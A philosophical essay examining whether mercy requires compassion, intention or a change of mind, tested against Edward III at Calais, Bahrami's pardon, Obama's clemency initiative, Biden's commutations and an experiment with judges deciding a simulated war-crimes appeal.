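Perry also uses intention to exclude leniency that is meant to hurt. In a variation on his example of the mafia informer, a president thinks the informer is not suffering enough in prison and pardons him so that his old associates will kill him. Unknown to the president, the man finds prison so unbearable that death comes as a relief. The pardon does him good only by accident, so it is not merciful.

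These examples show convincingly that the giver's state of mind matters, and that a missing intention can explain why an act isn't merciful. They are weaker evidence that an intention is enough, because supporters of the compassion account also deny that the duellist showed mercy. The dispute is about whether Edward did.

### Whose mercy was it?

Markosian would deny that Edward showed the burghers mercy. In a note to his discussion of Mercy Court, he says that if someone admits to being lenient out of concern for a third party, the person spared can insist that this was at most mercy towards the third party. It would be strange to say that Edward showed mercy to Philippa, who was in no danger. But the burghers could tell him that they owed their lives to his wife.

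Perhaps Philippa supplied the compassion for the mercy at Calais and Edward supplied the power. He felt no compassion for the burghers, but when he handed them over to her to do with as she pleased, she gained the power to free them, and doing so was her act of mercy. Edward was the instrument of her compassion, as a jailer is when he opens the door on a governor's orders. On this reading, the story is not a counterexample to the compassion account.

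This is a good reply, and it fits Froissart's wording, but it has some difficulty with Philippa's plea that Edward be merciful to the men out of love for her. She apparently thought he could show mercy for that reason, though someone begging for six lives is unlikely to choose her words carefully. The comparison with a jailer under orders is also poor, because Edward could have refused. It seems most natural to say that Edward did a merciful thing at his wife's request, and that she deserves most of the credit.

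The reply does not work for Bahrami, because she had no one like Philippa to supply the compassion. Movahedi's mother had begged Bahrami's parents for mercy, but Bahrami described the plea with contempt. Attributing the compassion to the Koranic tradition Bahrami was following would give up the claim that the person who shows mercy has to feel it. If compassion can reach a prisoner through a text that someone obeys, a judge who follows a humane rule can also show mercy without feeling compassion.

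Another reply is that Edward's act was merciful but Edward was not. Perry agrees that someone can act mercifully without being a merciful person. Murphy, who ties mercy's value to a compassionate character, could then treat compassion as necessary for being a merciful person. A man who spares prisoners only when his wife is watching lacks that character. But this reply concedes what Perry set out to prove, that a merciful act does not need to come from compassion.

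### Is the intention enough?

The intention condition seems too weak when the motive behind the intention is self-interest. Suppose a bandit is about to kill a traveller, and the traveller's brother offers him a bag of gold to spare the man. The bandit accepts and lets the traveller go. He has changed his mind, and he means the traveller to live, since otherwise the brother won't pay. Nobody forced him, because the brother had no way to threaten him. The bandit therefore meets all of Perry's conditions, but few people would call this mercy, because he sold the traveller his life.

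Perry might answer that a tempting enough offer constrains a greedy man as reliably as charm does. But then any strong motive that another person can appeal to would count as a constraint, including Edward's love for Philippa, and Perry would lose one of his two cases. It would be better to say that mercy is a gift, so someone who trades leniency for payment doesn't show it. This excludes the bandit but still counts Edward as merciful. It also makes Amnesty International's description of Bahrami's pardon relevant, since a pardon given in exchange for compensation would not be mercy on this view.

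Even this doesn't cover every case. A ruler may spare a prisoner because he expects the newspapers to admire him for it. He intends the prisoner to live and takes no payment, but the prisoner's life matters to him only as publicity, and he would kill the prisoner just as readily if the newspapers preferred that. People hesitate to call this mercy, as they hesitate over Augustus when they imagine he had only Livia's reasons.

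One could insist that whoever shows mercy must care about the recipient's good for its own sake. That would be a considerable retreat for Perry, because it excludes Edward, who wanted the burghers alive only because Philippa did. It would not make felt compassion necessary either, since Aquinas's God and Kant's cold benefactor might both meet the requirement.

Bahrami is harder to classify. Her wish to protect Iran's reputation resembles the ruler's wish for good press, though it is less selfish. But she also said that pardon is greater than retribution and that the Koran encourages it, which is a judgment about the act rather than its benefit to her. She thought it better to let her attacker keep his eyes, although she was not fond of him, did not think he had earned anything, believed he was unrepentant and dangerous, and wanted him locked up for life. If pardoning him for that reason was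 mercy, it was mercy on principle, and it supports the principled-judgment account better than the intention account. Her case is the stronger of Perry's two examples because Edward can be seen as merely carrying out Philippa's wishes, while Bahrami decided for herself and, by her own account, pity had little to do with it.

Perry also relies on the praise of observers in Iran and elsewhere, who called her act mercy. This is weaker evidence, because they saw a blind woman spare a weeping man, and many probably assumed that she pitied him. One would have to ask them again after they had read that she thought he should die in prison. Some might still call it mercy, and find it all the more impressive, while others might call it self-command or piety.

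### Must mercy be a change of mind?

Perry's most unusual condition for mercy is that the giver must first have been inclined to be harsh. He introduces it with a parent whose grown son has become a drug addict who lies, steals, turns violent and sells the parent's most treasured possessions. Nobody would blame the parent for turning him away. But the son always comes back when he is in pain, and the parent has never refused him. When he comes again, the parent helps him, as the son knew would happen. Perry says this is love and not mercy, because the outcome was never in doubt.

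Perry thinks philosophers have missed how dramatic mercy is. When people describe it, hearts soften, someone lowers a gun, and things happen at the last second. People beg a pirate for mercy because they know what pirates do and hope to change his mind. In O. Henry's story "A Retrieved Reformation", which Perry uses as an illustration, a lawman tracks down a reformed safecracker who is about to lose his new life. The safecracker gives himself away by opening a vault to save a trapped child. When he offers himself up for arrest, the lawman pretends not to know him and walks off.

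George Rainbolt had tried to capture this unexpectedness differently, first proposing that mercy is treating people less harshly than one would normally expect. Perry replies by imagining a town where drivers usually run people over. A driver there who avoids pedestrians to protect his bumper is doing something unexpected, but he isn't being merciful. Rainbolt later proposed that a merciful person has a fairly strong reason to be harsh and intentionally isn't. But the parent has a strong reason to refuse the son, so this proposal seems to count the parent as merciful after all.

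Perry concludes that the giver must feel drawn towards harshness, and that the order of the motives matters. Suppose you plan to cook for a friend with a broken leg, then learn that she has said mean things about you, and cook for her anyway. You were angry, but never enough to abandon the plan, and Perry sees no mercy in it. Now suppose you hear about the insults before you have made any plans, and you don't want to help. Then you think of her alone with nothing to eat, overcome your anger and cook the dinner. Perry calls this mercy. He counts any such shift in the strongest motive as a change of mind, including dropping an intention, losing one's anger or setting aside a policy.

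He finds ancient support for the idea. According to Tuckness and Parrish, classical writers thought mercy meant treating an offender more leniently than one otherwise would have, so an angry king who was about to punish cruelly but restrained himself was merciful.

The condition may exclude one of Perry's own cases. He writes that Bahrami suddenly changed her mind, and CNN's *Iran state media* (2011) reports the same account from Iranian state media. But on the day of the pardon she told Iranian television that she had only wanted the court to pass the sentence. The BBC quotes her as saying "I had no intention of taking his eyes from him." If so, she had no harsh intention to reverse, and Perry's analysis implies that she showed no mercy.

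It may not have been true. She had said in May that she wanted Movahedi blind, and years later she said she had discovered at the last minute that she couldn't do it. A harsh wish would be enough for Perry, so long as it was her strongest motive until she gave it up. Some of the other evidence for a long inner conflict is shaky. PRI reports that she struggled with the decision for seven years, but in the Irish Times version of what seems to be the same remark, she had spent seven years trying to get the sentence. She may well have wanted the blinding in May and stopped wanting it by the end of July, without being sure when she stopped.

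Still, it would be strange if we had to settle this before we could say whether she showed mercy. Suppose she had made up her mind a year earlier and told nobody. She would still have had the power to blind Movahedi, and she would have declined to use it for the same reasons. He might resent the year of terror, and we might even think worse of her for it, but sparing him would still have been mercy.

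Perry's condition also has odd results for people of good character. The prodigal son's father never shows any sign of meaning to turn him away, so Perry would have to say that the father shows love and not mercy, as he says of the addict's parent. Yet Christians have long told the story as a model of mercy. Aquinas's God cannot change his mind. Seneca's wise man is never angry, so he rarely has a harsh motive to overcome. If Perry is right, people have fewer chances to show mercy as they become gentler, and a king with a vicious temper has the most. That is hard to reconcile with the natural thought that a merciful person is someone inclined to act mercifully.

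The drama may belong to the person who needs mercy rather than to the person who gives it. Imagine a pirate who decided years ago never to kill a prisoner, but keeps this secret because it would hurt his business. His captive begs for his life, and the pirate lets him go. The captive has good reason to call this mercy, because he was helpless and terrified, and the pirate could have killed him but chose not to. He would probably still call it mercy if he learned that the pirate had made the choice in advance. The case of the addict's parent is different because the son counted on the help and was never afraid. That explains why the help feels less like mercy, so we don't need to look for a reversal in the parent.

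Perry is right, though, that a person who is never drawn to harshness may be doing something other than showing mercy. Nobody praises an ordinary driver for sparing pedestrians. Hopeless Generalist's blog post *Analysis of Mercy* (2013) suggests a weaker requirement, that one unselfish principle moves the giver towards severity, another, possibly the same one, moves them towards leniency, and they choose leniency out of compassion. Without the part about compassion, the giver must still feel drawn to the harsher course, but no reversal is needed, since the milder motive may have been stronger all along.

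On this weaker requirement, the friend who cooks on Wednesday despite Tuesday's insults can be merciful if the insults made her seriously hesitate. That seems better than making her mercy depend on whether she heard about them before or after she planned the dinner. The addict's parent might also count as merciful, if every new theft really tempts them to refuse. Perry would object that the outcome is still a foregone conclusion. But such a conclusion can be hard to reach every time, as many parents of addicts would say.

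The difference between the two requirements matters most when someone is lenient by habit or rule. Suppose a moneylender who has always collected his debts resolves one winter to forgive any borrower who falls ill. On Perry's view, the borrowers the moneylender was about to pursue receive mercy, because he has changed his mind about them. A woman who borrows the following year and falls ill does not, because he never intended to treat her harshly. Yet he forgives her debt under the same resolution, for the same reasons and at the same cost to himself. If he no longer thinks of the money as his to collect, Perry may be right about her. But if he still minds the loss and forgives her anyway, she has received as much mercy as the others.

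## Sharanda Jones: clemency granted by published criteria

On 18 December 2015 President Barack Obama shortened the prison sentences of 95 people. One of them, Sharanda Jones, had served sixteen years of a life sentence without parole for a nonviolent drug offence, her first offence of any kind. Obama had no connection with her. He chose her and well over a thousand others with the help of criteria that the Justice Department had published in advance, much as the moneylender resolved to forgive every borrower who fell ill.

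### Life for a first offence

CNN (2016) based its account of the case on court documents and interviews with Jones. In 1997 police and federal agents arrested more than a hundred black residents of Terrell, Texas, in an operation against crack cocaine. People who informed on others got shorter sentences. A couple who knew Jones phoned and pleaded with her for drugs while federal agents listened in. She agreed to look for a supplier, then told them she was back running her diner and her old contacts had gone. The couple later testified that she had previously provided them with forty kilograms of cocaine.

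Prosecutors had no physical evidence that Jones had ever possessed, bought or sold the drug. The court acquitted her on six counts and convicted her on one count of conspiracy. For the quantity involved, the federal sentencing guidelines allowed a maximum of about 24 years, so the prosecutors sought a longer sentence on other grounds. They treated a concealed-carry permit in her name as evidence of a gun, described her as a leader of the conspiracy, and said she had committed perjury by denying her guilt on the stand. In November 1999, when she was 32, the judge sentenced her to life. The main supplier received nineteen and a half years, and the couple received seven and eight years.

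An appeals court upheld the conviction, calling the evidence sufficient, "though only barely so". Jones spent most of her sentence in the same prison as her quadriplegic mother, who had received 17 years over the same conspiracy and died while still a prisoner. In 2009 a law student named Brittany Byrd, whose own mother had been in prison, came across the case. Jones had exhausted her appeals, so Byrd promised to take her petition to the White House. The White House's *President Obama Grants Commutations and Pardons* (2015) records that her life sentence of 10 November 1999 was commuted to expire on 16 April 2016. Jones said afterwards that she had left behind many women "who deserve the same mercy I was given".

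### The six criteria

The scheme dated from April 2014. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Announcing New Clemency Initiative*, officials would give priority to federal prisoners who met all of these conditions:

1. They would probably have received a substantially lower sentence for the same offence under current law.
2. They were non-violent, low-level offenders without significant ties to large criminal organisations.
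3. They had served at least ten years.
4. They had no significant criminal history.
5. They had behaved well in prison.
6. They had no history of violence, either before prison or in it.

Deputy Attorney General James Cole defended the scheme on grounds of fairness, and the announcement does not mention compassion. He said that old punishments out of line with current law erode people's confidence in the justice system, and that he expected the initiative to promote "equal justice under law".

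The U.S. Sentencing Commission (2017) counted more than 24,000 petitions under the initiative and 1,696 commutations, or about one for every fourteen petitioners. Obama granted 1,715 commutations over his whole presidency, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Obama Administration Clemency Initiative*.

Jones may not have met all six conditions. The judge had accepted that she was a leader of the conspiracy, so someone had to decide whether she could still count as a low-level offender. The U.S. Department of Justice later wrote that it gave priority to prisoners who met "most, if not all" of the conditions, which leaves room for cases like hers. The administration also had an unannounced rule against considering non-citizens, who made up about a quarter of federal prisoners. Officials later recommended some of them, but Obama commuted none of their sentences under the initiative.

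Few of the reasons cited by philosophers who explain mercy by reasons appear on the Justice Department's list, although deciding by criteria sounds like the principled-judgment account in practice.

### Card: hardship beyond what the offender deserves

In "On Mercy" (1972), Claudia Card argues that peculiar misfortunes can make an offender deserve mercy, but only if the punishment would also leave her worse off, compared with what her character deserves, than the people who stand to benefit from it.

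Jones clearly suffered more than she deserved, and nobody who gained from her imprisonment was in a comparable position. It is less clear that the excess came from a peculiar misfortune, because a harsh drug law, unlike an illness or a bereavement, falls on everyone convicted under it. Jones also had misfortunes of her own. She lost her mother in prison, and her daughter, who was eight when Jones went away, grew up without her. Card's principle would direct a president to those facts, but none of the six conditions concerns them. The conditions do bear on character, since a clean record and good behaviour in prison are some evidence of what a prisoner is like.

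Card thought an offender could deserve mercy, but found it hard to see an act as mercy if the agent was obliged to do it. She reconciled these views by distinguishing the justice of persons from that of institutions. In a passage Duff quotes with approval in *The Intrusion of Mercy*, she says mercy expresses justice in the people who hold the right to punish, and is not part of the justice of the institution that gives them that right. On this view, Jones could deserve mercy from Obama without having a claim on the Justice Department. It would then be odd for a department to administer mercy by checking files, unless it was only helping a particular person show mercy.

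### Tasioulas: charity against the deserved penalty

Tasioulas separates mercy from equity by dividing the judge's decision into two stages. The judge first works out what the offender deserves, including anything that lessens her blame, and then asks whether charity gives a reason to impose less.

He illustrates this with a woman who kills her violent partner in his sleep after years of abuse. Her desperation makes her less culpable than someone who kills for money, so she deserves less punishment, but she still deserves substantial punishment for an intentional killing. Yet nobody should have to endure the abuse she suffered, and most law-abiding people never face such a temptation, so imposing all of that reduced punishment would be too harsh. In a 1949 English case, a jury convicted a battered wife of murder and recommended mercy. The authorities commuted her death sentence to life imprisonment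 and released her in less than three years.

Tasioulas counts this kind of pressure as a ground for mercy, along with a deprived upbringing, sincere repentance, and grave misfortune that the full punishment would cruelly worsen. His example of misfortune is a father who illegally failed to fit a smoke detector and lost his whole family in a fire. Tasioulas accepts a theory on which the main purpose of punishment is to communicate condemnation to the offender, and this man can already think of little else.

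On almost any view, a life sentence was far more than Jones deserved, so in the two-stage account, reducing it was equity until it reached the term she did deserve. But she had already served sixteen years when Obama commuted her sentence. If she deserved ten, the commutation ended an injustice six years late and gave her nothing beyond justice. It could have been mercy in this sense only if she deserved more than sixteen years, which is hard to believe unless the nineteen and a half years given to the main supplier is a fair measure.

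The criteria also do not match Tasioulas's grounds for mercy. Good behaviour in prison might be weak evidence of repentance, but prisoners did not need to have shown remorse, had a terrible childhood or been seriously ill. So by his standards the initiative was mostly equity.

He does not object to criteria as such, however. He worries that an offender's sentence may depend on which judge hears the case, and he suggests legal rules to govern mercy where reasons alone do not settle the matter. He thinks the drawback is that rules may force officials to act against their deepest moral convictions. A published scheme with better-chosen conditions could therefore grant mercy in his sense.

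### Duff: compassion breaks into the courtroom

Antony Duff shares much of this theory of punishment but puts mercy outside it. He imagines going to confront a friend who has betrayed his trust and learning at the door that the friend's wife has just died. He would drop the matter at once. The friend is no less guilty, and his loss is not a punishment, but it would be callous to make him think about the betrayal now.

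A judge can be in the same position when an offender has lost his wife or learned that he is dying. Her role allows her to consider only certain facts. Duff approves, because a liberal state should not examine a citizen's whole life and character every time he breaks the law. But the judge is also a human being, and sometimes the offender's suffering demands a response that her role does not allow. If she is lenient then, she goes beyond her role, and Duff hopes she will occasionally do so.

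The closest thing to this in Jones's story is her mother's death. If a president had read about it and sent Jones home to her daughter for that reason, that would have been mercy of the kind Duff describes. Shortening her sentence because Congress now thinks such sentences are too long would not be, since Duff doesn't count leniency as mercy if it only gives offenders what they deserve.

Duff also says that the law cannot provide for this sort of mercy, and that the cases must be unusual. This seems to exclude any programme that prisoners apply to. Yet he insists that mercy treats like cases alike by its own standards, so if a judge spares one bereaved offender, another with a similar loss and a similar crime can complain if she does not spare him. Such a judge already follows unwritten criteria. If a legislature admired her decisions and made recent bereavement a ground for discharge, the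 next widower would be discharged for the same reason as the last. His judge would no longer have to step outside her role, but it would be strange if publishing the ground had abolished the mercy, when the legislators now share her concern.

### Mercy or corrected justice?

The end of the initiative offers a way to test whether the commutations were gifts or corrections. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, about 3,469 petitions from drug offenders that arrived after the end of August 2016 were still pending when Obama left office. Imagine two prisoners with the same offence, sentence and record. One posts his petition in August and is released, while the other posts his in October and remains in prison. The second man seems to have a real grievance, because the government has in effect told him that his sentence is too long and then left him to serve it. That suggests that the commutations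 were mostly overdue justice, since missing out on a gift would only have been bad luck.

The commutations were rough justice at best. Ray Bennett was sentenced to life for crack offences in November 1991, and Sandra Avery was sentenced to life in January 2007. The White House list shows both sentences expiring on 16 April 2016, the same day as Jones's. Nobody had worked out a separate term to fit each crime. The president could only end what was left of a sentence, and he chose the same date for most of the 95.

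Critics have complained about unevenness too. The Center on the Administration of Criminal Law's *The Mercy Lottery* welcomes the 1,696 commutations, but tells the stories of petitioners whom the president turned down and recommends taking clemency away from the Justice Department. Sunshine (2020) defends the scheme in *President Obama's Misunderstood Clemency Initiative*, drawing on interviews with the officials who ran it to argue that critics who call it bureaucratic, chaotic and limited have mistaken its aims.

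If the commutations were equity, Murphy would say they were not mercy, because justice would not have allowed Obama to leave Jones in prison for life. Perry thinks this contradicts centuries of usage. Most fourteenth-century English pardons for homicide reflected circumstances that we would now say reduced the killer's guilt. Later, when more than 300 offences carried the death penalty, the Crown used pardons to spare people for whom death was too severe. These pardons did justice in particular cases, yet people described them as acts of grace.

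Rulers have an interest in presenting the correction of their own bad laws as kindness. Tasioulas discusses the historian Douglas Hay, who argued that the propertied class in eighteenth-century England used mercy to keep a savage criminal code from provoking revolt, while taking credit for being humane. Tasioulas replies that this could hardly have worked unless people already believed in mercy. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks mercy is an illusion, but it doesn't show that any particular royal pardon was merciful.

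Still, Jones's clemency could be both just and merciful. Like the pirate's captive, she had a right to better treatment, but no court would hear her claim and she could not compel anyone to act on it. A president who grants such a claim does what is just, and whether he is also merciful depends on whether he acts for the prisoner's sake.

### What the people who read the files felt

Officials could apply the criteria without feeling anything about the prisoners. In the last four months of 2016 they reviewed some 6,195 petitions, about fifty a day including weekends. A lawyer moved to tears by a prisoner's letter still could not count six years served as ten. Criteria exist partly so that a bored colleague who reads the same file carefully will make the same recommendation.

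Tasioulas wants a "searching and empathetic scrutiny" of the offender's character and history, which a checklist cannot easily supply. Jones received it from Byrd, who identified with her before any official had opened her file. Byrd's role resembles Philippa's at Calais, except that Byrd could not rely on the ruler's affection and had to persuade him with a petition. Most of the 24,000 petitioners had no such advocate. Volunteer lawyers offered help to those who seemed to qualify, and for these prisoners the criteria had some of the effect that sympathy had for Jones, because they made officials look at people they might otherwise have ignored.

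If the officials who checked the files lacked compassion, a defender of the principled-judgment account can look for concern for the prisoners in the people who wrote the rules. Cole spoke of public confidence in the courts, and Tasioulas denies that leniency is mercy when the offender's interests are incidental to some other goal. Obama's explanation, that "the punishment didn't fit the crime", is at least about the offenders. Neither Cole nor Obama had to feel compassion to have these reasons. But a prisoner could reasonably want to know whether the rules existed for her sake or for the courts' reputation, even though she would go home on the same day either way.

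### Perry's answer: mercy spread across an institution

Perry asks why lawyers call a commutation mercy but don't use the word for a lenient sentence, when both may leave the prisoner with sixteen years. Part of his answer is that a president has a second level of discretion. A sentencing judge can usually choose within a range, but the law specifies what she must take into account, and a higher court can correct her. A president also chooses which considerations count. He may set his own standards, ignore them, or discard every petition unread, and no court will order him to reconsider. Publishing the six conditions did not change this, since a prisoner who met them all could not appeal if Obama refused her.

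Yet on Perry's own conditions Obama probably did not show Jones mercy, because he had never been inclined to keep her in prison and so had nothing to change his mind about. The government had changed its mind in a sense, since one official imposed a life sentence and another commuted it. Perry considers saying that officials share a single plan, which would make the commutation an act of collective mercy, but he thinks that theory is too controversial to rely on. His safer conclusion is that a pardon is an institutional analogue of mercy, in which one person makes the harsh decision and another relents.

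This explains the legal vocabulary well. Whether clemency is only an "analogue" of mercy depends on whether mercy requires a change of mind, and the case of the secretly gentle pirate gives some reason to think it doesn't. If it doesn't, Obama could have shown Jones mercy in the ordinary sense, provided he meant to relieve her.

Perry also explains why the pardon power makes people uneasy. He borrows a test from Philip Pettit, who thinks free citizens should be able to look the powerful in the eye without fear or deference. Prisoners who must beg for release cannot do this. Although the criteria did not bind the president, a prisoner with ten years served and a clean record could use them to argue for release instead of having to rely on pleading.

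### Two Supreme Court pictures of a pardon

The United States Supreme Court has described the pardon power in two ways that correspond roughly to gift and policy. In *United States v. Wilson* (1833), George Wilson pleaded guilty to robbing the mail, and President Andrew Jackson pardoned him for the capital offence, but Wilson declined to use the pardon. Chief Justice John Marshall called a pardon "an act of grace", a private though official act of the executive for the recipient's benefit. Like a property deed, it had no effect until the recipient accepted it, so Wilson was free to refuse.

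Oliver Wendell Holmes rejected this picture in *Biddle v. Perovich* (1927). President Taft had commuted Vuco Perovich's death sentence for murder to life imprisonment, and Perovich later argued that the commutation was void because he had never consented to it. Holmes wrote that a pardon is part of the constitutional scheme, "not a private act of grace from an individual happening to possess power". A president who grants one determines that a lighter punishment than the court imposed will better serve the public welfare. The president therefore doesn't need the prisoner's consent, just as the judge didn't need it to sentence him.

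Marshall's pardon looks much more like mercy, because one person gives it to another for that person's benefit. Read strictly, Holmes's version has the same defect as Kant's deportation of the surplus murderers, since the ruler is lenient for the sake of the state. But Holmes was settling the legal effect of a commutation, and a president can believe that a commutation will benefit the public and also want it to benefit the prisoner. Neither judge required the president to feel anything. Cole defended the initiative in terms close to Holmes's, while Jones spoke, as Marshall might have, of mercy that someone had given her.

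### Clemency by category

Under Obama's criteria, officials at least considered prisoners one at a time. In December 2024 President Joe Biden used much broader categories. On 12 December he commuted the sentences of nearly 1,500 people whom the prison service had moved to home confinement during the pandemic and who had spent at least a year there. On 23 December he commuted 37 of the 40 federal death sentences to life without parole. Soon after succeeding him in January, Donald Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people over the 2021 storming of the Capitol.

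Broad categories include people whom nobody would have picked out individually. Michael Conahan, one of the prisoners on home confinement, was a former Pennsylvania judge who had taken part in a scheme in which judges took money and sent children to private detention centres. Biden need not have wanted to help Conahan in particular. He wanted to free people who had lived at home without trouble, and Conahan was one of them. Conahan received as much mercy as the others did if it is enough to want relief for everyone in a certain position, but he received none if mercy must respond to something about the individual prisoner.

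In 2003 Governor George Ryan of Illinois emptied the state's death row, commuting 164 death sentences to life without parole and three to forty-year terms, because he thought the system of capital punishment radically inadequate. Duff does not count this as the kind of mercy he is discussing, which singles out one offender from others who deserve the same, though he declines to say whether it was mercy in some other sense. Biden had similar reasons for sparing 37 prisoners. He did not want the next administration to resume executions that he had halted, and he left out three men convicted over terrorism or hate-motivated mass murder. In his statement he condemned the prisoners he was sparing and grieved for their victims. On the compassion account, these stated reasons are not enough for mercy. But someone who believes that the state should not kill these prisoners can believe it partly for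 their sakes. He then spares each of them for a reason that concerns that prisoner, even if the reason is the same for all 37.

Two of the 37, Shannon Agofsky and Len Davis, asked a federal court to block their commutations because they thought courts would examine their appeals more closely if they still faced a death sentence. Under Marshall's view of pardons, they might have been entitled to refuse, but Holmes had ruled that a prisoner in their position was not. Biden may have meant to benefit them, but they had good reason to doubt that the milder sentence was better for them.

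### Whose decision was it?

Biden's staff signed many of these grants for him with an autopen, a machine that reproduces handwriting. In March 2025 Trump declared the pardons signed this way void and claimed that Biden had known nothing about them, though he conceded that a court would have to decide, according to TRT World's *Trump declares Biden's autopen-signed pardons 'void'*. Most legal scholars think using the machine does not affect a pardon's validity. In TRT World's *Can Trump overturn Biden's pardons if they were signed by autopen?*, the law professor David Levine points out that the Constitution does not require the president to sign by hand, and that nobody doubts a banknote because the treasury secretary did not sign it personally.

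The harder question is whether Biden made the decisions. Fox News' *DOJ continues Biden autopen probe* reports that investigators were asking whether he personally approved each name on the lists, and quotes his reply: "I made the decisions during my presidency." In July 2025 he told The New York Times that, for the large groups, he had approved the standards for choosing prisoners but had not gone through the individual names.

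On that account he did what the moneylender did. A person who adopts a rule for the sake of those it will help can show them mercy without knowing who they are, and Obama could have done the same for every prisoner who met his six conditions. But this works only if officials apply the rule correctly. Emails described in *Biden clemency blitz left DOJ scrambling as many commutations bypassed normal vetting* (Schemmel, 2026) show Justice Department officials trying to interpret and correct grants that had bypassed the Office of the Pardon Attorney, which normally reviews petitions. If an aide listed someone by mistake, that prisoner was lucky, like a condemned man whose warrant a clerk has lost. And if, as Trump alleges, aides chose the prisoners without consulting Biden, any mercy came from the aides, who were using Biden's power.

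No court has settled the matter, and news reports conflict on whether the criminal inquiry is still open. The Western Journal's *DOJ Ends Investigation Into Autopen Scandal With Zero Charges* relays a CBS News report that prosecutors were dropping it, while a senior official told Fox News that it was continuing. Even a hostile column, *How Bulletproof Are Joe Biden's Pardons?* (Green, 2026), concedes that Trump's declaration has changed nothing and that nobody has gone back to prison because of it.

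Green notes that Biden signed his son Hunter's pardon by hand, and infers that he cared more about it than about the thousands of others. The signature is slight evidence, but the conclusion is easy to believe. A father's love for his son is the kind of feeling the compassion account requires, so on that account Hunter Biden has a better claim to have received mercy than the prisoners his father freed by category. Joe Biden had also at first promised not to grant his son clemency.

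## One war-crimes appeal decided by judges, students and language models

Nobody can repeat Joe Biden's decision with a stranger in his son's place to see how much a father's love contributed. Researchers can come close to this with invented cases. They write two versions of a case that differ mainly in how appealing the defendant is, give them to different judges and compare the rulings. If the more appealing defendant does better, they say that sympathy influenced the judges. Sympathy here means only a favourable response to an appealing defendant, whatever the judge felt, which is less than Hume and Smith meant by the word.

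### One general, two biographies

The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn designed the experiment that others later repeated with language models. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (2016), they report how 32 US federal judges decided a simulated appeal in just under an hour. In later work, they give the number of judges as 31. Their *Online Appendix* contains the case file.

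Each judge played a member of the appeals chamber of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, the United Nations court that tried crimes from the wars of the 1990s. The appellant was a retired general whom the trial court had sentenced to 27 years for aiding and abetting murder, persecution and attacks on civilians. During the Bosnian war he was the most senior officer in a neighbouring country's army. He oversaw the supply of ammunition, fuel and training to an armed group in Bosnia, and arranged for his own army to keep paying officers who were fighting for the group. He knew that the group was committing grave crimes. It shelled and sniped at one town's residents for years and massacred hundreds of civilians in another.

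The prosecution and the defence agreed on these facts and disagreed on one point of law. The defence argued that a person aids and abets a crime only if his help is "specifically directed" at it. The prosecution denied that the law required this, but accepted that the general's help was not specifically directed at the crimes, so he had to go free if the defence was right about the law.

Some judges read that the general was Ante Horvat, a Croat who later became vice-chairman of a Croatian-Bosnian reconciliation commission. His lawyers wrote that he deeply regretted all the bloodshed. Other judges read that he was Borislav Vuković, a Serb who chaired a party called United Serbia. According to the prosecution, he had mocked the tribunal and told the trial court that his "only regret about the war is that too few of Serbia's enemies died". The two men had given the same help to the same kind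 of group, and their later opinions do not affect what aiding and abetting means.

Spamann and Klöhn also varied the precedent, the earlier decision that the judges could consult. In one version, the appeals chamber had used the words "specifically directed" in passing while explaining a different kind of liability. In the other, it had examined the requirement at length and rejected it, but the defendant in that case had helped members of his own army and had been at the scene of the crimes. A careful judge could find grounds for not following either decision. In his letter of invitation, Spamann told the judges that he was studying legal reasoning and the role of legal materials, and did not mention the general's character. The law professors whom the researchers surveyed predicted that the precedent would matter more than the general's character.

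### How the judges ruled

Contrary to what the professors expected, the precedent made no detectable difference, while judges upheld Vuković's conviction 45 percentage points more often than Horvat's. Seven of the 17 judges who had Horvat's case upheld his conviction, so about six in seven of those who had Vuković's case must have upheld his.

The samples are small, and some of the votes are doubtful. Two of the ten judges who did not uphold Horvat's conviction gave reasons for upholding it, and apparently entered the wrong answer. Another of the ten wrote that there had not been enough time to form a judgment, and one gave no reasons. At least one judge who voted to free Vuković also seems to have entered the wrong answer. Correcting the two mistaken votes on Horvat would raise the votes to uphold his conviction from seven to nine of 17. That still leaves a large gap, but the exact figure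 of 45 points deserves little weight.

The judges' written reasons concentrate on the precedent, the statute and the effects of adopting each rule. Spamann and Klöhn say that the reasons never mention the defendant's characteristics. A small exception is a judge who upheld Horvat's conviction and complained that Horvat had done nothing to restrain the killers at the time, "whatever remorse he expresses after it was over". If Horvat's regret influenced any of the judges who sided with him, they either didn't notice or didn't think it proper to say so.

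The experiment's design doesn't support calling this result mercy towards a repentant general. No judge read about a general with an unremarkable character, so the gap may reflect hostility to Vuković more than goodwill towards Horvat. The two men differ in nationality and career as well as in regret. Horvat's brief denies that he is personally responsible for the crimes, so he is hardly repentant. The judges could only uphold or reverse the conviction, and reversing it means finding that the general committed no crime. Clemency is for people who did commit one, so a judge who thought Horvat guilty had no lawful way to show him mercy.

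We also can't tell from the rulings what anyone felt. The tearful judge and the calm judge both gave the thief five years, and an experimenter who saw only the sentences could not tell the judges apart. One federal judge may have warmed to Horvat, while another may have thought, without much feeling, that a man working for reconciliation did not belong in prison, and so found the defence's legal argument a little easier to accept.

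### The same appeal in seven countries

Spamann, Klöhn and colleagues later gave the appeal to 299 judges from Argentina, Brazil, China, France, Germany, India and the United States in *Are There Common/Civil Law Differences and Precedent Effects in Judging* (2020). The general's character influenced these judges too, and the researchers again estimated that it had a larger effect than the precedent.

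This time the researchers tried a stronger precedent. They gave some judges outside the United States a disguised version of the tribunal's real decision about Momčilo Perišić, the Yugoslav general whose case was the basis for the one in the experiment. The tribunal had acquitted Perišić because his help was not specifically directed at the crimes, but another panel of its judges later rejected that reasoning at length. Experienced judges had therefore disagreed about the question in the experiment. When the law is this unsettled, a judge can choose the answer she prefers without feeling that she is breaking a rule.

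The judges in this larger study also set a prison term, and those who had voted to free the general did so by imagining that their colleagues had outvoted them. Setting a term is closer to a decision about clemency, because a court may legitimately consider a defendant's regret when it chooses a penalty. But the researchers explained the task with an example term of 10, 25 or 40 years, assigned at random, and the example influenced the terms the judges chose. So some judges were lenient because of a number in the instructions, which had nothing to do with mercy.

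A more sympathetic party does not always do better. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car-accident case and found no evidence that sympathy for either side affected the rulings. One possible explanation is that nobody in the car-accident case was as provocative as Vuković, a general who wished that more of his enemies had died. If so, the judges in the war-crimes appeal were mainly reacting against him. This is only a guess, because the two cases differ in many other ways.

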